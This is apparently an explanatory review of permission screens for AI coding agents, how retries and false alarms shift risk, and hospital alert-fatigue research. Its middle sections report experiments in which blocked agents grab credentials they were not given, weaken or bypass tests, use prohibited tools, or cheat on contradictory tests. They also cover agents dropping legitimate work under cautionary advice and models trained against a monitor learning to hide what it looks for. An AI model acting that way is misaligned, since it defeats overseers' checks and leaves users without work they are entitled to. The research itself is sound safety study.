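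The post also compares sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for later review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

Both companies measured false alarms on their own employees' work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files, that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. The screen checked 160 actions. It let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Another 93 actions skipped the screen because they were edits inside the project, and including them raised the share of unauthorised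 actions that got through to 81.0%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the difference in tasks.

In November 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba, on the same tasks. Each product's screen judged its own agent's actions.

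| Product | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The screens in Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones, the reverse of what a useful screen should do, although none of the differences was statistically significant. On a second set of tasks, involving banking and the workplace chat program Slack, the false-positive rates were about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. The rate of 0.4% on Anthropic's internal work evidently doesn't carry over to other work.

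The high miss rates need some qualification because, across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool output. A person in the screen's place would also have had to guess. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of projects, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, a restriction the request didn't mention.

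When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions with an added sentence in each request stating what the agent could change, both kinds of error fell.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

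(The rates for the original requests differ from the first test because the screens don't always repeat a verdict. Claude Code's missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.)

The added sentence reduced both errors because it gave the screen information it had lacked, which a different threshold could not have done. However, the sentence came from the answer key, so it was always correct and complete, and users who write their own will leave things out. Clearer requests also helped the agents, which proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when they too received the sentence and started the tasks afresh.

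Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code's screen reduced misses but caused many more false alarms. Opus 5.5 refused every one of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. Misses therefore fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 unauthorised actions, while false alarms rose from 23 to 134 of the 224 authorised actions from the banking and Slack tasks.

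Yang and colleagues also tested Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output, using a common screening procedure with nine models. With the original requests, adding tool output and details of the affected files or jobs left misses almost unchanged, at 59% compared with 58%, but reduced false alarms from 25% to 16%. When the limits were stated, adding tool output alone reduced misses from 9% to 2%. The output often shows who owns a job that the command identifies only by number. Withholding it protects the screen from planted instructions but increases both misses and false alarms. The study didn't put such instructions in the screen's input, so its results don't show whether the protection outweighs the additional errors.

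### Commands that look the same but do different things

Even with a clear request and the full conversation, a screen sometimes can't judge whether a command is safe, because the command's effect depends on code the screen hasn't read. Developers often use "make clean" to remove temporary files, but each project defines what the command deletes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a file the user needs. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

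Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command. A screen that reads only the request and command must therefore block both or neither, unless its verdicts vary by chance, so its false-positive rate on these tasks equals its detection rate. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues ran its screen on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so Anthropic's own model might have done better or worse. The researchers' stricter screen, which read the full conversation, reduced harm to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

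The Caper system saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there before the screen decides whether to approve it. The screen receives a short report of which files changed and which network connections the command attempted. If the screen rejects the command, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason; otherwise, the changes stay. With these reports, the screen blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins, and harm fell to 7.8%.

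Asking the model to predict the effects did not work as well. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the screen still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. The cautious screen in the bandit experiment had the same difficulty, because it could not try an arm to find out whether caution was warranted. Caper can try the command first because it can undo the result. This adds about half a second for each approved command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one.

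This works only for effects inside the workspace. Nobody can recall an email or a bank transfer once it has gone out, so Caper keeps the network off while the command runs.

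## Experiments on agents whose way forward is blocked

After a denial, a coding agent usually drafts another action. If the denial was a false alarm, the new action replaces an acceptable one and may be worse. The screen could also miss something harmful in each new draft. A refusal may also lead the planner to propose stranger or riskier plans.

### What retrying does to the risk

Suppose 1% of a planner's drafts are harmful, the screen misses 10% of those, and the planner draws new, independent drafts until one passes. Any single draft has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and passing (0.01 × 0.10). Its chance of being acceptable and passing is 0.99 × (1 − a), where a is the false-positive rate. The planner carries out the first draft that passes, so the probability that this plan is harmful equals the harmful share of all passing drafts. With base rate b and miss rate m,

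P(harmful) = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − a)).

False alarms remove acceptable drafts from those that pass but leave the missed harmful ones. As a rises, the harmful share therefore grows.

| False-positive rate | Tasks finished with one draft | Harm, one draft only | Harm, up to three drafts | Harm, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.20% |
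| 90% | 10.0% | 0.10% | 0.27% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 9.2% |

A planner that stops after one refusal causes harm in 0.1% of tasks, whatever the false-positive rate, but it finishes fewer tasks than one that retries. At a false-positive rate of 90%, it finishes one task in ten, and 1% of the finished tasks end in harm, the same share as with unlimited retries. Retrying leads to harm in more tasks because more tasks are finished, each with the same risk. A person who keeps resubmitting a refused request has the same effect.

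Capping the number of retries limits the risk. With at most n drafts, the risk is bm(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q), where q is the probability that the screen refuses a draft, and it never exceeds n times 0.1%. At the false-positive rate of 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its employees' work, retrying barely raises the risk even without a cap. At the false-positive rate of 91% that RoboSafe reached on household chores, unlimited retries would raise the risk to 1.1%.

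Caps on the number of drafts matter much more when the screen's errors are correlated. Suppose the screen rejects every acceptable plan in half of all tasks and none in the other half, so that the average false-positive rate is still 50%. In the first half, only a harmful plan that the screen misses can pass. A planner with unlimited retries gets one through after about 1,000 drafts on average, so about half of all tasks end in harm. A cap of 20 drafts reduces that share to 1.0%, and a cap of three reduces it to 0.2%. Correlation can also help, because a screen that reliably detects one kind of harmful plan will still reject it on the tenth attempt.

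If the screen never missed anything, m would be zero and false alarms would only waste time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof, and then study a check that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Language models wrote up to 200 programs for each coding problem, basic tests accepted or rejected each program, and a larger set of tests showed which accepted programs were wrong. More attempts could not lower the chance that an accepted program was wrong. Problems that took many attempts also tended to be harder and to produce more wrong programs that passed the basic tests. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free.

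The formula assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the planner proposes next. If 5% of the drafts after a refusal were harmful instead of 1%, a false-positive rate of 50% would raise the risk to 0.6%, not 0.2%.

### The nearest plan that the screen allows

An older argument predicts such a change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, called the problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that a planner ranks plan X highest because of X's results, and that similar plans often have similar results. If the designers add a penalty that covers X, the planner's next choice is therefore likely to be the most similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover.

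The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so its programmers penalise that. It then plans to use cocaine instead, so they penalise every prohibited drug. The AI then considers inventing a drug that isn't prohibited. Each fix appears to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of other options.

The argument has three assumptions. First, the planner must choose plans by their results, or search in some other way that favours X's neighbours for the same reasons as X. Second, the situation must allow too many plans for anyone to list all those neighbours. A ban on the centre square works in noughts and crosses, for example, because anyone can check that no other square plays the same role. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. As evidence that the problem occurs in practice, Arbital cites businesses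 that respond to a new law with the closest practice it doesn't cover.

One commenter on the article objected that a system built to maximise a stated goal, with penalties for bad methods, would be unworkable for many other reasons, so sensible developers wouldn't build one. Current coding agents aren't built that way, but developers train them to complete tasks, which could produce some of the same behaviour.

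Yudkowsky's argument concerns plans that should be blocked. After a false alarm, the nearest alternative is similar to an acceptable plan, so it will often be acceptable too. If the screen wrongly stops the office agent from deleting old records, the agent may move them to an archive that deletes them after a year. The risk of an unacceptable alternative is greater when the screen rejects all similar plans, because the planner must search further from its first choice.

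Arbital recommends that AI systems choose only from approved kinds of plan, instead of from any plan that isn't prohibited. This would close many of the gaps but also produce more false alarms, since an approved list excludes every acceptable plan that nobody thought to include.

A planner can also learn such behaviour during training. Researchers have found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for.

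### Longer routes within the rules

The experimental evidence is mostly indirect. Researchers have blocked agents with access limits, broken tools and correctly applied rules, none of which is a false alarm. But these agents had lost a route to a legitimate goal, as a planner stopped by a false alarm would, so their responses give some idea of how that planner would react.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, both without restrictions and under a strict security policy. The policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited internet access to a list of approved sites. The agents received no description of it and discovered each limit only when a command failed. The policy made seven tasks impossible, and success on the other 82 fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

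The agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Most of the additional failures occurred on the 32 tasks where the standard solution no longer worked but another solution did.

| Tasks | Success, no restrictions | Success, strict policy | Cost relative to no restrictions |
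|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution still works (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| Only another solution works (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

This comparison comes close to measuring how much worse agents do when fewer plans are available to them. The agents could still complete all 32 tasks, but they had to find a less obvious route. Before the restrictions, they had done nearly as well on these tasks as on the other 50, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

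To see where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict policy and read all 200 records. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate held steady on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all of the extra cost came from detours, such as compiling a tool from source code when the agent couldn't install it the usual way. Like the robots that went around imagined hazards, the agent took unusual and expensive routes that were not in themselves dangerous.

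Counting only finished tasks would miss much of this cost. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least of the 12 agents, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%.

### When agents turn to forbidden actions

In some experiments, blocked agents also broke rules. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the agents' working environment for 102 software repair tasks. Six of these faults were persistent barriers that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent could not change. For each run, the researchers identified the step at which the agent's own error messages had made it clear that outside help was needed.

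The eight models tested reached that step in 98.6% of runs with persistent barriers, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued until they reached the study's limits, mainly a budget of 80 steps.

Some of the later calls were unsafe. Chen and colleagues counted any attempt, successful or not, to obtain credentials the agent had not been given or to weaken or sidestep the tests of its work. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one such attempt in 18.0% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.1% and Kimi K2.5 in 3.3%.

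Every unsafe attempt came after the agent had enough evidence to conclude that it couldn't proceed alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents turn to unsafe methods once ordinary repairs have failed. The timing supports this less than it seems to, because agents had that evidence so early that most of a typical run came after it.

These barriers also differ from false alarms in the evidence they leave. An agent can check who owns a folder and learn that it has no permission to change it. A mistaken verdict from a screen leaves no such evidence, and a second attempt may be reasonable because a clearer version of the same plan could pass.

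*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that were blocked through no mistake of their own. Each of its 979 simulated scenarios offered a safe tool for completing a task and a dangerous one that the instructions prohibited. The safe tool always returned an error, even when the agent called it correctly, and the error message explained that the fault lay elsewhere in the system. If the agent didn't use the prohibited tool, it received up to 12 increasingly forceful messages urging it to finish, for example by citing a deadline or a shortage of money.

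On average, the models used the prohibited tool in 46.9% of scenarios. That figure combines the effects of the broken tool and the messages. Before any message arrived, OpenAI's o3 used the prohibited tool in about 2% of scenarios, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, used it in about 58%. An agent that gave up was sent the next message, so it had no way to end the scenario by stopping. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

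For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so every correct program failed. Each rejection of a correct program was a false alarm, although it concerned correctness and not ethics. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and to stop if the tests contradicted it, so they counted any program that passed as cheating.

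GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. Letting models try again with feedback after a rejection raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate from 80% to 83% on the original tasks, where the tests were sound. The retries that helped agents recover from their own mistakes therefore also gave them more opportunity to cheat when the tests were wrong. The models were from 2025.

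### Explained denials and abandoned work

An agent that knows why the screen refused an action has less need to guess at alternatives. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a screen that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Five Qwen models worked as customer service agents in simulations of a shop, an airline and a phone company. When the screen denied a call, one version reported only that the call had not run, while the other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

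| After a denial | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls, including repeats | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Actions the agent later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Overall task success | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without a screen, task success was 72.7%. An action counted as recovered only if the agent first met the requirement it had missed. The improvement in recovery is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in task success between the two kinds of denial could be. Many of the denied actions broke the companies' policies and should never have gone ahead, so the low recovery rates don't mean that over 90% of denials prevented useful work.

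Two results come closer to measuring false alarms. Of the 1,702 blocked calls, 164 broke only two rules that were stricter than the policies the agents had received. In separate tests, agents could read customers' records but had no permission to change anything. Attackers' success rate with direct instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on the phone company's tasks, which rarely required changes, stayed at about 75%. Explanations couldn't help agents complete the tasks that did require changes, because the agents had no way to obtain permission.

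Sankar and colleagues also had the screen's software search for a permitted version of a denied call, within limits meant to preserve the user's intent. For 88 of 252 denials caused by wrong details in a call, the search found a change that the rules allowed, such as a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search only on records of past denials, so the agents never received the suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same change on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. Agents that found the change may have had easier tasks, so the difference doesn't show how much the suggestions would help.

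*AgentGuard* shows agents responding differently. Its guardrails are written advice that the agent receives before acting and can ignore. Each of the 100 test tasks combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Reviewers compared 300 runs with the advice to 300 without it.

In 55 of the 300 advised runs, the agent left legitimate work undone because of the advice. In only 7 did the advice lead to a new abnormal action, such as a change outside the task's scope. This is some evidence against the idea that an overcautious screen pushes agents towards dangerous plans, but it comes from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a screen that could not block anything.

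The overall fall in completed legitimate work was small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers' count of 55 is more direct evidence that legitimate work was lost, although the reviewers could see which runs had received the advice. The share of runs that handled everything correctly, including the planted problem, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

### Letting an agent report that it is blocked

An agent that can ask a person for help has an option besides using an unsafe workaround or abandoning the task. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a tool for requesting human help, and instructed the agent to use it when a barrier persisted. In its request, the agent had to describe the obstacle, what it had tried and what help it needed.

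| Runs at persistent barriers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after the barrier was clear | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued to the study's limits | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe attempt after the barrier was clear | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Comparing the two versions gives better evidence than the timing of the unsafe attempts, because the same models faced the same tasks and barriers in both. The agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so the improvement came from adding an explicit way to ask for help and an instruction to use it. The effect varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of unsafe attempts fell from 18.0% to about 4.4%, but Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7% of runs.

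Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect when the check was wrong. When agents could end a task by flagging it for human attention, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how an agent should respond to a false alarm, and it suggests that letting agents report false alarms can prevent much of the harm.

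The option to ask for help also led agents to give up too soon in some runs. Some of the faults in Chen and colleagues' study were temporary and disappeared after one or two more attempts. In ten runs with such faults, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair. Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. An agent that reports every false alarm at once would similarly send people cases that a small revision could have resolved.

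In a further test with Qwen3-Coder 30B, the researchers removed the barrier whenever the agent asked for help. They also added software that recognised the pattern of failures and reminded the agent to review its options. With the reminder, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%.

A language model rated 3,149 of the requests from the main experiment. By its ratings, nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out some of what the agent had already changed or checked. The person taking over would have had to find this out before continuing. To decide whether to override a possible false alarm, that person would also need the rejected plan and the screen's reason for rejecting it.

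## Hospital alerts that clinicians override or cannot override

For more than twenty years, hospitals have studied how people decide whether to override an automated warning. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the drug interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes. The doctor corresponds to the AI planner, and the alert software corresponds to the ethics screen. Doctors can dismiss most of these alerts with a click, but a few are hard stops, which they cannot override.

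### Override rates and correct overrides

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Two studies of other kinds of alert found lower override rates. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), they overrode 37% of alerts about common painkillers, which appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs.

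Many overrides are correct, as with approval prompts for coding agents, although researchers often treat override rates as a measure of alert fatigue. In the blood pressure study, the most common reason for an override was that the clinician would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to the alert but still counts as an override. In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already had a drug of this kind, but only about 4% of the others. They were evidently telling cases apart, although earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient.

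Some alerts reach the wrong person or come at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that tells doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It fires when a doctor opens that task before the pharmacists have finished their part, so the doctor can do nothing useful except dismiss the alert.

A doctor with a lower override rate can have worse judgment. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts call for a change to the order. A doctor who judges every alert correctly overrides 95% of them. A doctor who reads none and accepts one in five at random overrides 80%, but misses about 40 of the 50 that called for a change.

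Researchers estimate how many overrides are correct by having pharmacists or doctors review patients' charts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) compared such reviews in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Depending on the study, the reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy-alert overrides appropriate, and 0% to 95% of drug-interaction overrides. Reviewers within a study rarely disagreed (their agreement was 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect), so the spread must come mostly from differences in the alerts and in each team's criteria.

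Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a better measure in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review gave explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. It used the number of alerts clinicians receive, which does not measure how they respond. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

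Ray and colleagues suggest a way to tell fatigue from selective judgment. A fatigued clinician should dismiss all kinds of alert at similar rates, whereas one who misjudges a particular risk will wrongly dismiss mainly the alerts about that risk. Fewer alerts would help the fatigued clinician, but the clinician who misjudges a risk needs a clearer explanation of the danger and could miss it more often if there were fewer alerts.

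One proposed definition of alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Its proponents acknowledge that nobody has tested it. It would also be hard to apply in a hospital that has used alerts for years, because the baseline might already reflect fatigue.

### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers have two main explanations for why clinicians might respond less to alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians receive so many alerts that they lack the time or attention to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert the more often they see it. Removing uninformative alerts relieves overload, but reducing desensitisation requires retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

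Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for acceptance to fall, so the reminders are the clearer test.

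If overload is the cause, clinicians who receive more alerts at once, or more uninformative ones, should accept a smaller share of them. A million alerts were too many to check by hand, so Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

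The results fit this prediction. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in the acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated reminders with a 10% relative fall. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a similar clinician who gets four would be expected to accept 14%, and one who gets five about 10%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference, so the problem seems to be the number of alerts within a visit rather than the clinician's overall workload.

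If desensitisation is the cause, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders for long enough to test this. Acceptance of one peaked early and then dropped, but that reminder was for flu vaccination in people over 65, and patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

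This is useful evidence for overload but weaker evidence against desensitisation, because clinicians may have stopped reading reminders in general long before a new one arrived among more than 4,000 others a year. The new reminder's acceptance rate would then start low and stay low. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, as desensitisation would predict.

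The study was observational, so the cause of the 30% figure is also uncertain. It compared clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital gave the same clinician one reminder fewer. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and leave less time to deal with each, and the study adjusted for illness only approximately. Low acceptance could also be a cause of more reminders and more repeats, rather than a result, because a vaccination reminder that a doctor ignores will probably come back at the next visit.

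Repeats are also an imperfect stand-in. When a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of a later override was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% when the clinician had first accepted it. This could reflect habit, or the original reason for the override might still apply. An earlier chart review, which Ancker and colleagues cite, links the number of alerts more directly to mistakes. Experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with these overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

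*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some found alerts tiring because each took effort to interpret. Others had stopped reading familiar ones, and one compared clearing them to a game of "whack-a-mole". The interviews suggest that the same doctor can sometimes experience both effects. Several doctors became more careful after making a mistake, then went back to clicking automatically.

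These accounts also show that little can be learned from clicks alone. Many of the doctors could recognise an alert by its title or colour and dismiss it quickly without feeling fatigued. Some of the alerts they dismissed quickly still prompted a useful thought. Response times would not distinguish these cases from alerts that nobody noticed.

### A nearly hard stop for two drugs

If clinicians ignore a warning, a hospital can block the order instead. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, in a trial published in 2010. The alert concerned taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, which made it a good candidate for a block.

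The alert, which Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to either this alert or the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

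| | Nearly hard stop | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The university's ethics board ended the trial early, after about six months, because four patients in the hard-stop group had received a drug late when they needed it immediately. The drug was warfarin for two of them and the antibiotic for the other two. None came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because its members thought the block would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave some patients with the existing practice.

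At the control group's rate, 194 alerts would have led to about 26 desired responses instead of 111, so the block added about 85, or roughly 21 for each of the four delayed treatments. Whether that benefit justifies the delays depends on how many of the 85 drug combinations would have caused serious bleeding, which the trial didn't measure. If a patient needed both drugs and the block made the doctor give up, the trial would count the response as "desired", so a false alarm could count as a success, and the 111 may include some of the four delays.

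The cost-based threshold rule requires a higher probability of harm for a block than for a warning, because a mistaken block can leave the patient without treatment until the doctor finds a way around it. A hospital that turns a warning into a block should therefore limit it to cases where harm is more likely.

The software would need to know a good deal about the patient to identify those cases for this pair of drugs. When Penn Medicine described the trial, about 300 patients a year at its hospitals were still receiving both drugs, sometimes with good reason, as in some cases of HIV. A doctor may know of a reason that the rule does not include, and a block makes the doctor spend time proving it. The result is also a warning for designers of ethics screens, because this rule was unusually well founded and still delayed necessary treatment.

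### Nurses and bedside monitors

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. The alarms don't prevent clinicians from acting, so the main danger of false alarms is that a nurse responds late to a real emergency.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly reported the child's condition and staff intervened or called a colleague to the bedside, or should have done so. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward. They then timed how long nurses took to look in on a child after a potentially critical alarm that sounded with no clinician in the room, and compared these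 times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
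| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, responses were slower across the whole range when there had been more useless alarms. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer after 80 or more such alarms. A hospital that tracked only the median would have missed the delays on the ward.

The sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A child whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours differs from other children in many ways, and the nurse may have had more to do elsewhere. The longest delays also come from few cases, as the highest group had only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

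A larger study by Bonafide and colleagues made such adjustments, and the association disappeared. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the study covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. Other circumstances affected response time, but the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not.

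| Circumstance | Median response when it applied | Median response otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a potentially lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| Nurse caring for one patient (compared with more than two) | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| Child had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| No family member in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

Bonafide and colleagues infer that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate whether an alarm signals a threat to life. The nurses they studied responded faster to the most dangerous kind of alarm and to children who had already needed help, and more slowly when a relative was there to call them. Tiredness seems to have slowed them too. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, response times grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. If that rate held through a twelve-hour shift,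 responses in the last hour would take more than four times as long as in the first.

The larger study makes it less likely that a burst of false alarms slows nurses down within hours, but its two-hour window would not detect a slower effect. Only about one alarm in 235 was actionable, and nurses could learn over months or years that most alarms don't matter. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 minutes for the rest. This fits gradual learning from false alarms, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising which alarms can wait.

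Newer wearable devices have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found 48 studies that examined their alerts, of which 30 reported mostly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some hospitals had switched alarms off because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not cope with them.

### Evidence for and against a "cry wolf" effect

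Hospital studies rarely separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of sicker patients or heavier workloads. Laboratory experiments can separate them because researchers control how many alarms are false. Researchers expect a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore true alarms or respond to them late because many earlier alarms were false.

In one experiment, 138 students worked on a task while receiving alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, a pattern called probability matching. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may do the same with alerts.

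Probability matching, which here means answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a quarter of them at random, that person misses three quarters of the true alarms on average. Under the rule that weighs the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms, the person should answer every alarm if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and none if it is less than three times as bad. Answering some at random makes sense only if a miss is exactly three times as bad.

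In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a task like flying while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. When more of the alerts were false, the pilots complied less often but did better at the flying task. Ignoring an unreliable alarm therefore has the benefit of leaving more attention for other work.

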